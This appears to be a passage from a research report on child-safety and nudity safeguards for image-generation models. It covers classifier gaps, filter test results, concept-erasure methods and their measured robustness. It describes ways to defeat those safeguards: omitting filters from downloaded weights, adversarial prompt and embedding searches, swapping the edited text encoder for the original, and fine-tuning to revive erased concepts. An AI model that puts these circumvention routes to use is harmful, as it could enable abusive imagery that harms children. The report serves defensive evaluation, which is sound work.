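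The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. It therefore missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include a member of ROOST's staff, praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes. They think other classifiers probably have similar biases, but other developers do not publish comparable figures. They add that US racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance, which makes the cause harder to identify.

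ROOST lists further limits from the model card. The classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, OpenAI has not tested it on video, and precision on the fixed test set may differ greatly from precision on live traffic, for the reason in the worked example above. OpenAI also cautions that a score alone cannot establish abuse and that trained people must review the images, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). The 48% estimate is for images that people uploaded to a chatbot, so it may not apply to screening an image model's output, which may contain a different mix.

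### How filters perform on hosted models

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives results for a set of filters used together. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that violate its policies, ran them through the complete system and recorded whether the user received a harmless picture, the filters blocked the request or the picture, or an unsafe picture got through. It tested both versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, as well as the preceding release.

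| System | Unsafe picture shown, all categories | Sexual prompts: harmless picture | Sexual prompts: blocked | Sexual prompts: unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

The apparent fourfold improvement on sexual prompts, from 2.07% to 0.52%, is consistent with a drop from four failures to one out of 193 prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe pictures shown. If the true failure rate were 2%, a test of 193 prompts would still produce one failure or none about a tenth of the time.

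The middle columns are more useful for thinking about open weights. Across all categories, Sunburst's filters blocked 21.9% of prompts, and most of the rest led to harmless pictures. The filters blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts, so OpenAI's protection against sexual images depends heavily on blocking. Some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures, so this figure does not show what the model would draw without filters.

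Testing a fixed set of prompts also gives only a lower bound on what a determined adversary could achieve. *RISE* (2026) used an automated search to find adversarial prompts for recent hosted models, and human reviewers confirmed that the models produced prohibited images. For nudity, it reported per-prompt success rates of 1.52% to 5.06% against the strictest setting of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, with three attempts per prompt. Even the lowest rate implies a 95% chance of success within about 200 prompts.

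On a hosted model, though, the operator could notice any of the 200 prompts. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes how the company monitors its services for attempts to sexualise children, checks uploads against known material, and reports the CSAM it finds. Since November 2026, ChatGPT has also warned users who try to find such material and paused their access for 24 hours. If each attempt set off a pause, 200 attempts would take more than six months, and repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities well before then. People can open new accounts and some attempts will escape notice, so the real delay is shorter. Still, the operator can make each attempt slower and riskier, which a success rate does not measure.

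The operator can also repair a filter after it fails. OpenAI reports that, since launching image generation in GPT-4o, it has repeatedly retrained its safety model using problems it found in practice. A new classifier on the operator's servers applies to every user from their next request, and users cannot go back to the old one.

### Filters on downloaded models

All three kinds of filter belong to the program around the model, so anyone running a copy of the weights on their own computer can leave them out. For example, the developers first gave the model to researchers without the original safety checker, which they added three days before the public release.

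In the security game, omitting a filter adds almost nothing to t₁, the time an adversary needs to adapt the model, and the success rate per attempt returns to that of the unfiltered model. Research that makes filters more accurate or harder to fool does not help against an adversary who omits the filter, since even a perfect classifier would then protect no better than a bad one. A patch reaches only the people who choose to install it, and the developer has no log of attempts to show that a patch is needed.

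Publishing a filter also lets anyone test pictures and prompts against it in private, with no limit on attempts, and then use what they learn against a hosted service that runs the same filter. OpenAI avoids this by having approved organisations send images to its CSAM classifier over the internet, so they never receive the classifier itself. Rando and colleagues argue that filters in general should be openly documented so that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses, following the computer security principle that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its parts. Their own work supports them on one point, since hiding the 17 concepts did not stop people from recovering them. The case for restricting access is stronger for a CSAM classifier, because few outsiders could lawfully test it on real material.

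Shipping a filter with open weights still helps people who want one. Stable Diffusion could produce inappropriate pictures that the user had not asked for, and a filter that is on by default blocks some of these. A filter also helps companies, schools and hobbyists who build services on open-weight models. Because they host the model themselves, their users can't remove the filter. Some licences require deployers to run one, and a small team doesn't have to build its own before launch if the developer supplies a working filter with documented thresholds and known gaps.

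Free tools can fill part of the gap when the developer supplies no filters. OpenAI's free moderation service classifies both text and images. ROOST's software, Coop, connects classifiers to a queue for human review and a channel for reporting to NCMEC. OpenAI requires organisations to have both before it grants access to the CSAM classifier. ROOST says that thousands of registered providers report too little abuse material or none, and blames a lack of tools more than a lack of will. ROOST makes such tools, so it has an interest in that explanation, but the explanation is plausible for operators without a safety team.

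## Editing the weights to remove a concept

A weight edit is part of the model that people download, so they can't simply leave it out as they can a filter. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) goes further, claiming in its abstract that the edit removes a concept permanently and that even someone with the weights cannot circumvent it. The body of the paper says, more cautiously, that circumvention is not easy.

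### ESD: training the model away from a concept

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs a word or short phrase for the concept and no pictures. It aims for a model that produces a picture x with a probability proportional to

P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^λ

Here P₀(x) is the probability that the original model produces x, P₀(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept c, and λ is the strength of the edit. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, one with a 90% chance of showing the concept and one with a 10% chance. With λ at 1, the edited model should produce the second picture nine times as often as the first.

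A diffusion model's noise predictions correspond to the slope of the logarithm of these probabilities. Taking that slope turns the formula into a target for the prediction:

target = ε₀(∅) − λ × [ε₀(c) − ε₀(∅)]

The subscript marks the original model's predictions. This is the guidance formula with a negative scale. Safe Latent Diffusion also pushes predictions away from unwanted content, but does so each time someone generates a picture. ESD trains the push into the weights:

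1. The developer makes a copy of the denoising network and freezes the original.
2. The copy generates a partly finished picture from the prompt c.
3. The original network predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with c and once with an empty prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into the target.
4. The program adjusts the copy to reduce the squared difference between its own prediction for c and the target.

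Gandikota and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 updates, using one picture each time. If the original network predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.3 with c, the target for λ = 1 is 0.2 − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1. Ordinary guidance then strengthens the edit. At a guidance scale of 3, the original model's guided prediction is 0.5, while the edited model's is 0.2 + 3 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.1, assuming its prediction for the empty prompt has not changed.

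The result depends on which weights the developer trains. Cross-attention weights respond to the words in the prompt, while the others contribute to an object's appearance whether or not the prompt names it. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights. It removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and barely affected other artists. ESD-u trains the other weights, and it also removed parts of his style from other artists' pictures. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity because models sometimes draw nudity when the prompt does not mention it. However, *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that ESD-u can significantly degrade other concepts.

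### UCE: remapping the words

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, UCE, that calculates new weights for two matrices in the cross-attention layers without any training. One matrix turns a word's embedding into a key, which determines which regions of the picture draw on that word. The other turns the embedding into a value, which determines what those regions receive.

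Let W₀ be one of these matrices, E the set of concepts to erase and P the set to preserve. For each concept cᵢ in E, the developer chooses a replacement c*, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. The desired output for cᵢ is then vᵢ = W₀c*. UCE finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ over E of |Wcᵢ − vᵢ|² + Σ over P of |Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ|²

The first sum is small when erased concepts produce their replacements' outputs, and the second when preserved concepts produce the same outputs as before. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which a computer can find in under a minute:

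W = (Σ over E of vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ over P of W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) × (Σ over E of cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ over P of cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Here cᵀ is the embedding written as a row, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. The inverse exists only if the embeddings of the listed concepts span the embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes UCE with a third term that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts.

A three-dimensional example shows what remains after the edit. Suppose W₀ is the identity map, which returns every embedding unchanged, and the embeddings of "church", "building" and "steeple" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The developer wants "church" to produce an ordinary building and the other two words to work as before. The three embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, so the second bracket is the identity matrix. The first bracket is therefore the solution W, with rows (0, 0, 0), (1,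 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

As intended, W sends (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and leaves the other two embeddings unchanged. A paraphrase such as "a house of worship with a tall spire" might have the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), which W sends to (0, 0.6, 0.8). The 0.6 component now points towards "building" instead of "church", but the 0.8 component still points towards "steeple" because the developer chose to preserve steeples. The denoising network therefore gets an embedding that represents a building with a prominent steeple, and may well draw a church.

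The edited model can still draw the removed concept because the edit changed only how the network processes words. The layers that draw stone walls, arched windows and spires are unchanged. An edit can therefore break the link between a word and a picture without removing the model's ability to draw the picture.

*VisualErase* provides evidence of this in real models, using a probe that works back from pictures and gives the model no text. After UCE had erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4, the success rate of ordinary prompts fell from 35.6% to zero, while the probe's fell only from 42.4% to 41.5%. Because the probe starts from pictures, it may supply some of the content itself, so its success rates could overstate what the network would draw unaided.

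### Training against adversarial prompts

Erasing a single word can leave much of a concept accessible through other words. *AEGIS* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared a model's noise predictions for "nudity" and four related words before and after ESD erased "nudity". The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and its closest synonym, but hardly at all for the three more distant words. After the erasure, ordinary prompts still produced nudity 20.4% of the time, and an automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded 76.1% of the time.

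Several methods therefore include a search for adversarial inputs in the training. They alternate between two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, the program searches for an embedding that makes the current model produce the concept.
2. With that embedding fixed, the program adjusts the weights so that it no longer works.

AdvUnlearn, from 2024, uses ESD's objective for the second step, according to *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025). It also penalises changes in how the model responds to a set of harmless prompts. STEREO, from 2025, follows the same alternating pattern. In one test it made 3,000 search updates for every 200 erasure updates and took 30 minutes on an H100 graphics processor.

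Most of the work is in searching for adversarial inputs, and a search that uses less compute finds weaker ones. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) showed that the shortcuts in earlier methods produce embeddings that represent the concept poorly. Its method, S-GRACE, steers the search towards embeddings whose meaning is close to the concept, and takes four minutes. The paper compared S-GRACE with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 142 prompts that lead to nudity and counting any body part that NudeNet detected. The table gives success rates for those prompts and for the most successful of three automated searches.

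| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 92.3% | 100% | 14.1 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 14.0% | 80.0% | 14.4 | 30.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7% | 21.1% | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| STEREO | 3.5% | 31.0% | 15.7 | 30.2 |
| S-GRACE | 2.1% | 14.8% | 15.0 | 29.4 |

Some figures for earlier methods come from previous papers with matching settings, so small differences between methods mean little. But the difference between the two success rates is large for every method. An adversary facing S-GRACE would need 141 ordinary prompts or 19 adversarial prompts for a 95% chance of success, according to the attempts formula.

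Violence and illegal activity were harder to remove than nudity. After editing with S-GRACE, ordinary prompts still produced violence 6.9% of the time, and the most successful search did so 38.6% of the time. For illegal activity, the rates were 12.2% and 73.5%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the more complex meaning of these concepts. Van Gogh's style was much easier to remove, and none of the searches recovered it.

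### Why the same defence gets different scores

Published success rates for attacks that try to recover nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 after AdvUnlearn range from under 1% to 80%, depending on how researchers apply and test the method. Yin and colleagues report 21.1% for one automated search. Li and colleagues report 64.8% for the same search, because they applied AdvUnlearn to the denoising network to match the other methods in their comparison. AdvUnlearn is most robust when it edits the text encoder, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*. The measured rate also depends on the detector. In *VisualErase*, the same search succeeded 23.2% of the time by NudeNet's count, but only 0.7% by a stricter check for recognisable anatomy.

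Attack success also depends on the adversary's access to the model. Farashah and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with three existing lists of adversarial prompts and found an average attack success rate of 1.4%. Such lists resemble what a user of a hosted model might try. Searches that adapt to a particular edited model often need its weights, so their higher success rates are more relevant to open-weight releases.

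Edits to the text encoder have a further weakness in open-weight releases. The encoder is separate from the denoising network, which the edit leaves unchanged. Yin and colleagues present this as an advantage, since other models that share the encoder can use the edited version. But users can also replace the edited encoder with the original, so the edit protects those who keep it but does little to stop someone determined to produce the concept.

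### Two defences from 2026

Li and colleagues found that "nudity" is far from the centre of its own concept. Their method, AEGIS, therefore replaces the word's embedding in the ESD target with a learned embedding that is closer to the centre. Adding this change alone to ESD reduced the success rate of the search from 76.1% to 26.1%. AEGIS also trains against adversarial prompts and limits side effects without a list of harmless concepts to preserve. If part of an update would move the weights further from their original values, AEGIS removes some or all of that part.

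In the nudity test, the most successful of three searches against AEGIS succeeded 12.1% of the time, compared with 45.8% against STEREO and 80.1% against AdvUnlearn. All three methods edited the denoising network in this test. AEGIS's CLIP score was 30.3, slightly below the original model's 31.1.

TEA, the method proposed by Farashah and colleagues, edits the text encoder. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the concept. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the encoded versions apart, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. If it succeeds, the denoising network cannot treat the two kinds of prompt differently. Farashah and colleagues express this as a bound:

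R(concept prompts) ≤ R(harmless prompts) + ½ × d

R is the share of pictures that show the concept, and d measures how well the best classifier in a given class can separate encoded concept prompts from encoded harmless ones, from 0 (no better than chance) to 2 (perfectly). If R is 1% for harmless prompts and d is 0.1, R is at most 6% for concept prompts.

The bound applies only to prompts like those used to measure d, and adversarial prompts may not resemble them, so the evidence for robustness has to come from experiments. Training on 250 pairs took five seconds and reduced the average success rate of the three lists on Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 92.6% to 1.1%. Of the methods compared, TEA also had the lowest attack success rates when the searches had full access to the model.

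### A 2023 attack and newer defences

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham et al., 2023) soon disproved the claim that nobody could circumvent these edits. Its attack recovers an erased concept by learning a new embedding that stands in for it, without changing any weights. Someone running a downloaded model can supply such an embedding directly, whereas users of a hosted model can usually enter only text.

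*VisualErase* reports results for this attack, five searches for adversarial prompts and the text-free probe. The table gives success rates for Van Gogh's style on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with the most successful of the five searches in the third column. An automatic classifier identified the style.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Attack by Pham and colleagues | Text-free probe |
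|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 76% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD (2023) | 2% | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| AdvUnlearn (2024) | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO (2025) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase (2026) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn resists adversarial prompts almost completely, but the older attack, which uses learned embeddings, recovers the style nearly half the time. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE is also vulnerable to this attack. STEREO does much better, probably because its training searches for similar embeddings. The text-free probe, which STEREO's training did not cover, still succeeded 46% of the time and recovered one celebrity's likeness from STEREO in 94% of cases.

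The corresponding results for nudity are harder to interpret. By the stricter check, the attack succeeded 49.3% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 46.5% against ESD, but only 3.5% against the unmodified model. Because it did worse against the unmodified model than against the edited ones, its success rate is not a reliable measure of how much each edit removed.

### Removing the ability to draw the concept

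VisualErase trains the network on pictures as well as words. It takes pictures that show the concept and uses an image editor to make a matching version of each without it, adding clothing to remove nudity or replacing the face to remove a celebrity. It then trains the network to turn a noisy version of the original picture into the edited version.

The training target follows from the way diffusion models add noise. Let z be the compressed original picture, z′ its edited counterpart, and α and σ the amounts of picture and noise at a given step. The noisy picture is zₜ = αz + σε. A network that predicts the noise ε̂ implies that the clean picture is (zₜ − σε̂) / α. Setting this equal to z′ gives the prediction that leads to the edited picture:

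target = (zₜ − αz′) / σ

The network learns to make this prediction both with the original prompt and with an empty one, whereas ESD sets a target only for the prediction conditioned on the concept's name. A further term keeps the network's behaviour on the edited pictures close to the original model's.

Experiments with parts of the method support the distinction between stopping a model from responding to the words for a concept and removing its ability to generate that concept. When the developers trained only the prediction that uses the prompt, the text-free probe still recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time, not much below the 76% for the unmodified model. Training only the prediction with an empty prompt reduced this to 2%, and training both reduced it to zero. The choice of weights also mattered, since the probe succeeded 46% of the time when the developers used the complete training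 objective but changed only the key and value matrices, which UCE edits.

For nudity, the highest success rate across all seven attacks was 0.1% by the stricter check. In some pictures the model had drawn a blur over the body instead of clothing. The stricter check can miss explicit pictures, so the true rate may be higher. The developers ran these tests themselves, and an attack designed to defeat VisualErase might do better.

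### Damage to related concepts

Erasing a concept can also make the model worse at drawing harmless things that resemble it. In the UCE example, if (0.6, 0, 0.8) were the embedding of "clock tower" instead of a paraphrase for a church, the edit would change it in the same way. A stronger edit that catches more paraphrases is likely to affect more of these harmless concepts.

Two studies measured this damage on Stable Diffusion. *Beyond Text Prompts* erased guns and the tench, a fish, then tested whether the model could still draw similar objects. Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased one dog breed and measured how often a classifier recognised the others in the model's images. The table shows how often the models drew each of these related concepts correctly.

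| Erased concept | Neighbour tested | Unmodified model | After ESD | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Camera | 93% | 68% | 87% |
| Gun | Phone | 98% | 80% | 94% |
| Tench | Goldfish | 98% | 76% | 60% |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | Other dog breeds | 100% | 50% | 49% |

The last row uses ESD-x, the variant that trains only the cross-attention weights. ESD-u did worse, at 42%. UCE degraded images of cameras and phones less than ESD did, but degraded images of goldfish more.

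Despite these losses, the edits did not remove concepts completely. In a model edited with ESD to remove guns, ordinary prompts produced a gun only 2% of the time, but the more successful of two searches for adversarial prompts did so 47% of the time. For UCE, the rates were 8% and 36%.

Adding reference pictures to the training can make the damage worse if the method does not separate the concept from other things in the pictures. After editing with Co-Erasing, an earlier method of this kind, the model never produced a gun from ordinary prompts, but its score for cameras fell to 40%. *Beyond Text Prompts* uses a range of related prompts and compares features at several image sizes. It kept cameras at 92% and reduced the more successful search to 4%, so better design can improve both results. Shi and colleagues' method, which explicitly protects neighbouring concepts, kept the other dog breeds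 at 79%, but the erased breed was still recognisable in 16% of pictures.

Damage also grows with the number of edits. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase up to 1,000 artists' styles from one model. At 100 styles, the FID was 15.1, close to the unmodified model's 14.5. At 500, it was 72.4, and the CLIP score had fallen from 31.3 to 21.1, which suggests the model no longer followed everyday prompts well. A developer could not use UCE in this way to protect a long list of named people, and no list could include everyone whose photographs are online.

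CSAM raises a different difficulty because it combines concepts that a developer may want to keep separately. Yin and colleagues tested a harmless combination, a flamingo in a snowy mountain landscape. S-GRACE reduced the success rate of an adversarial search from 90% to zero, while the CLIP score fell only from 31.4 to 31.1. They report that the method can preserve the model's ability to generate flamingos and snowy landscapes separately. It is unknown whether this works for a combination as varied as CSAM.

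### Newer transformer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which is from 2022. ESD's principle carries over to newer models fairly directly. A flow-matching model predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to move the unfinished picture, instead of the noise. The version of ESD in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) applies negative guidance to these velocities:

target = v₀(∅) − λ × [v₀(c) − v₀(∅)]

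One method adds a term that reduces the attention the network gives to the words for the erased concept. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead treats erasure as reward optimisation, training the model to produce pictures that score higher.

UCE depends more on a model's design. It works on any model with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX instead process words and picture regions together in joint self-attention, so developers must adapt UCE before using it on these models. MACE works on even fewer models because it relies on diffusion-specific denoising schedules. It does not apply to autoregressive models, which generate a picture piece by piece.

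Methods that edit only the text encoder avoid much of this problem. Farashah and colleagues used TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5-large, a transformer model, and tested it with the three lists of adversarial prompts for nudity:

| Method | Average success rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42.8% | 32.3 |
| SAFREE, applied during generation | 25.1% | 31.9 |
| DES, an earlier text-encoder edit | 24.9% | 32.1 |
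| TEA | 7.5% | 31.1 |

TEA was clearly the most effective of the three, but it also lowered the CLIP score the most. With TEA applied, attacks still succeeded more than six times as often on the transformer model as on Stable Diffusion v1.4, although the unmodified transformer model was much harder to attack. The same edited encoders also lowered attack success rates on FLUX.1-dev without further training.

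The comparison includes only two other methods because most of the training-based ones do not work on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Good results on the 2022 model are therefore weak evidence about the models that developers release today. None of these attacks changes the model's weights, and Farashah and colleagues leave open whether TEA would withstand further training.

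## What fine-tuning does to edited weights

The attacks described so far leave the edited weights unchanged. Someone who has downloaded the model can also fine-tune it, which can bring an erased concept back. This can happen accidentally, when a user fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose, or deliberately, when a user trains it on pictures of the concept. Developers have had more success preventing accidental recovery than deliberate relearning.

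### Recovery by accident

*Erased but Recoverable* tested an ordinary situation in which a developer erases "gun" from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a user then customises the model on four pictures of a dog. The user trains for 200 steps with DreamBooth, LoRA or Custom Diffusion, which changes only selected weights. The table shows how often prompts for a gun succeeded before and after training with two of these methods. The last two columns cover two automated searches for adversarial prompts. SHACE is the paper's own defence, explained below.

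| Weight edit | Fine-tuning on dog pictures | Ordinary prompts | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | None | 2% | 20% | 47% |
| ESD | DreamBooth | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| ESD | LoRA | 6% | 60% | 28% |
| UCE | None | 8% | 36% | 8% |
| UCE | DreamBooth | 10% | 48% | 14% |
| UCE | LoRA | 10% | 42% | 8% |
| SHACE | None | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| SHACE | DreamBooth | 6% | 16% | 8% |
| SHACE | LoRA | 2% | 18% | 8% |

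For ESD, the rise from 2% to 24% means that 11 ordinary prompts, rather than 149, are needed for a 95% chance of success. The second search, however, became less successful against ESD after fine-tuning, possibly because its prompts suited the edited model better than the fine-tuned one. A developer who ran only that search would have concluded that training on dogs made the model safer. Small differences in the table mean little. Most of the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so a rise of four points would be only two more pictures.

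Nudity came back more readily in some models. After DreamBooth training on the dog, Co-Erasing's nudity rate rose from 2% to 30% for ordinary prompts and from 12% to 77% for the first search. UCE's rate for ordinary prompts rose from 28% to 54%. A good score at release therefore does not reliably predict how the same model will perform after a user has customised it.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues had earlier named this effect concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the edited models on harmless pictures. In one test they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. A face classifier then recognised the erased people in 95.0% of portraits from the ESD model, up from 14.4% before fine-tuning. For MACE the figure rose from 4.2% to 39.1%. In a smaller test with ten erased celebrities,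 20 steps of fine-tuning brought some of them back in the MACE model. The recovery may have been so strong partly because pictures of other celebrities are much closer to the erased concept than dogs are to guns.

Fine-tuning barely changed UCE's result in the celebrity test, which went from 0.1% to 0.4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues think its remapping works well for concepts that depend on particular words, such as names, and less well for broader ones. In their test of self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, 64.9% of UCE's pictures were already unsafe before fine-tuning, so there was little erasure to reverse, and the share rose to 67.0% afterwards.

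Some erased concepts also returned when the prompt didn't mention them. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased cars from a model, but after fine-tuning it drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane. A company that fine-tunes an edited model could therefore show its customers content it believed the developer had removed. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer or the company would be responsible, but do not answer.

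Two later papers report similar results. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content for every method examined, according to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). George and colleagues ordered the training subjects by how closely each related to the erased concept, so their experiment falls between accidental recovery and a deliberate attack. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading methods for removing unsafe content largely failed even after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data.

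### Why harmless training revives a concept

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified model in which the denoising network is a single matrix. Erasure sets the matrix to zero in the directions that represent the concept. Fine-tuning then pushes the matrix in directions that depend on the new pictures. Unless these are exactly at right angles to the erased directions, part of each push goes back into them. For one erased direction and one training direction, the overlap γ is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The resulting change in the erased direction is at least

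2√(1 − α) × √γ / (αλ + 1 − α)

α is the share of the noisy picture's variance that comes from the original picture, and λ measures how much the fine-tuning pictures vary in the erased direction. If α is 0.9 and γ is 0.01 (an angle of about 84 degrees), the change is at least 0.06 when λ is 1 and at least 0.33 when λ is 0.1. A small overlap can therefore have a large effect when the fine-tuning pictures vary little in the erased direction, because they then do little to constrain the weights in that direction. Real denoising networks are not linear, and Suriyakumar and colleagues do not know whether the result extends to them.

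*Erased but Recoverable* looks for the cause inside the real network. Each attention layer contains several heads, which process the picture in parallel and produce separate outputs. Fine-tuning changes some heads much more than others. After erasure and then fine-tuning, the heads that usually change least gave outputs closer to the original model's than other heads did. The paper infers that fine-tuning tends to move these heads back towards their original behaviour, which reverses any part of the erasure that depends on them.

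SHACE, short for Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure, therefore keeps the erasure out of those heads:

1. The developer fine-tunes the original model on five subjects unrelated to the target, using DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, and saves a copy every 200 steps up to 1,000.
2. For each head, the program compares the outputs of these copies with those of the original model. It finds the eight main directions in which the outputs vary, stored in a matrix U₀ for the original and U for the copy, and calculates |U₀ᵀU|² / 8. The result is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they are entirely different. The program also measures how much the strength of the outputs changes.
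3. It selects the 30 cross-attention heads that remain most stable across all the training runs.
4. The developer erases the concept with a version of ESD's target, while the weights belonging to those 30 heads stay fixed.

SHACE did well in most of the tests with harmless fine-tuning. After 600 steps of DreamBooth instead of 200, ordinary prompts produced a gun 8% of the time. The rate was 4% when the user's subject was a person or a vase, and 4% with two fine-tuning methods that weren't used to choose the heads. The edited model learned the dog about as well as an unedited one. SHACE was less effective against nudity. After DreamBooth training, ordinary prompts produced nudity 6% of the time and the first search produced it 26% of the time, so ten adversarial prompts would have a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

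The paper's comparisons only partly support its explanation. With no heads fixed, the success rate of ordinary prompts for guns rose from zero to 34% after DreamBooth training. With the 30 stable heads fixed, it rose to 6%, but it reached only 4% with either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads fixed. The first search's success rate rose by 6 points with the stable heads fixed, 8 with random heads and 10 with the least stable, which are small differences in a test of this size. Fixing some heads clearly helped, but choosing the stable ones mainly made the erasure stronger to begin with, since the first search succeeded against the unadapted model 10% of the time with stable heads fixed and 34% with random ones.

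### Training a model to resist relearning

Someone who wants to restore the concept can fine-tune the model on pictures of it. To make this harder, a developer can simulate the attack before release. A training program copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy on harmful pictures for a few steps, and measures how well the copy predicts noise in such pictures. It then adjusts the original weights so that a copy fine-tuned in the same way would do worse, and repeats this many times. Pan, Gao and colleagues proposed an early defence against malicious fine-tuning in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, inspired by catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old abilities when they learn new ones.

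Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, add such a rehearsal to existing methods such as ESD and UCE. Let θ be the model's weights, L_f(θ) its error on harmful pictures and L_r(θ) its error on harmless ones. One simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, with step size τ, gives

θ′ = θ − τ∇L_f(θ)

where ∇L_f is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. In addition to the ordinary erasure objective, the developer minimises

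−L_f(θ′) − ζ × [L_r(θ′) − L_r(θ)]

The first term rewards a high error on harmful pictures after the simulated attack. The bracket is the damage that the attack does to harmless pictures, and ζ sets how much weight this receives. For a small step, the expression is approximately

−L_f(θ) + τ|∇L_f(θ)|² + τζ × ∇L_f(θ) · ∇L_r(θ)

Minimising the middle term makes the gradient small, so relearning starts slowly. One step reduces the error on harmful pictures by about τ|∇L_f|², so a gradient a tenth as long makes the first step a hundred times less effective. Minimising the last term makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so a step that improves the model's drawing of nudity should worsen its drawing of related harmless concepts, such as skin. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction.

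They tested the idea on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with prompts for nudity. The table shows the percentage of nude pictures before fine-tuning, after 50 and 300 steps on a varied set of harmful pictures, and after 300 steps on harmless ones. For the unmodified model, the figure was 97.2%. RECE extends UCE by searching for other embeddings of the erased concept and removing those too.

| Method | Before | 50 harmful steps | 300 harmful steps | 300 harmless steps |
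|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, all weights | 6.3% | 32.4% | 55.6% | 14.8% |
| ESD with meta-unlearning | 0.0% | 2.1% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 26.8% |
| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1.4% | 24.7% | 25.4% | 4.2% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 16.2% | 22.5% | 7.8% |
| RECE with meta-unlearning | 4.2% | 7.0% | 13.4% | 5.6% |

Meta-unlearning works fairly well against harmless fine-tuning, but it mostly delays recovery when the fine-tuning is harmful. After 50 steps, an adversary facing ESD with meta-unlearning would need 141 attempts for a 95% chance of success. After 300 steps they would need eight, compared with four for ESD alone. This is what one would expect if the defence makes the slope shallow only near the released weights, because further training moves the weights out of that region. The self-destruction was also incomplete. After one harmful step, the UCE version drew nothing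 recognisably human for the word "woman", but within 12 steps its pictures of women had improved, though they were still low quality.

Li, Gu and colleagues' method, ResAlign, simulates a whole fine-tuning run more cheaply. *Erased but Recoverable* describes it as using a Moreau envelope, which replaces the sequence of training steps with a single optimisation problem. In its standard form, this treats the fine-tuned weights as the θ′ that minimises

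L(θ′) + |θ′ − θ|² / 2ρ

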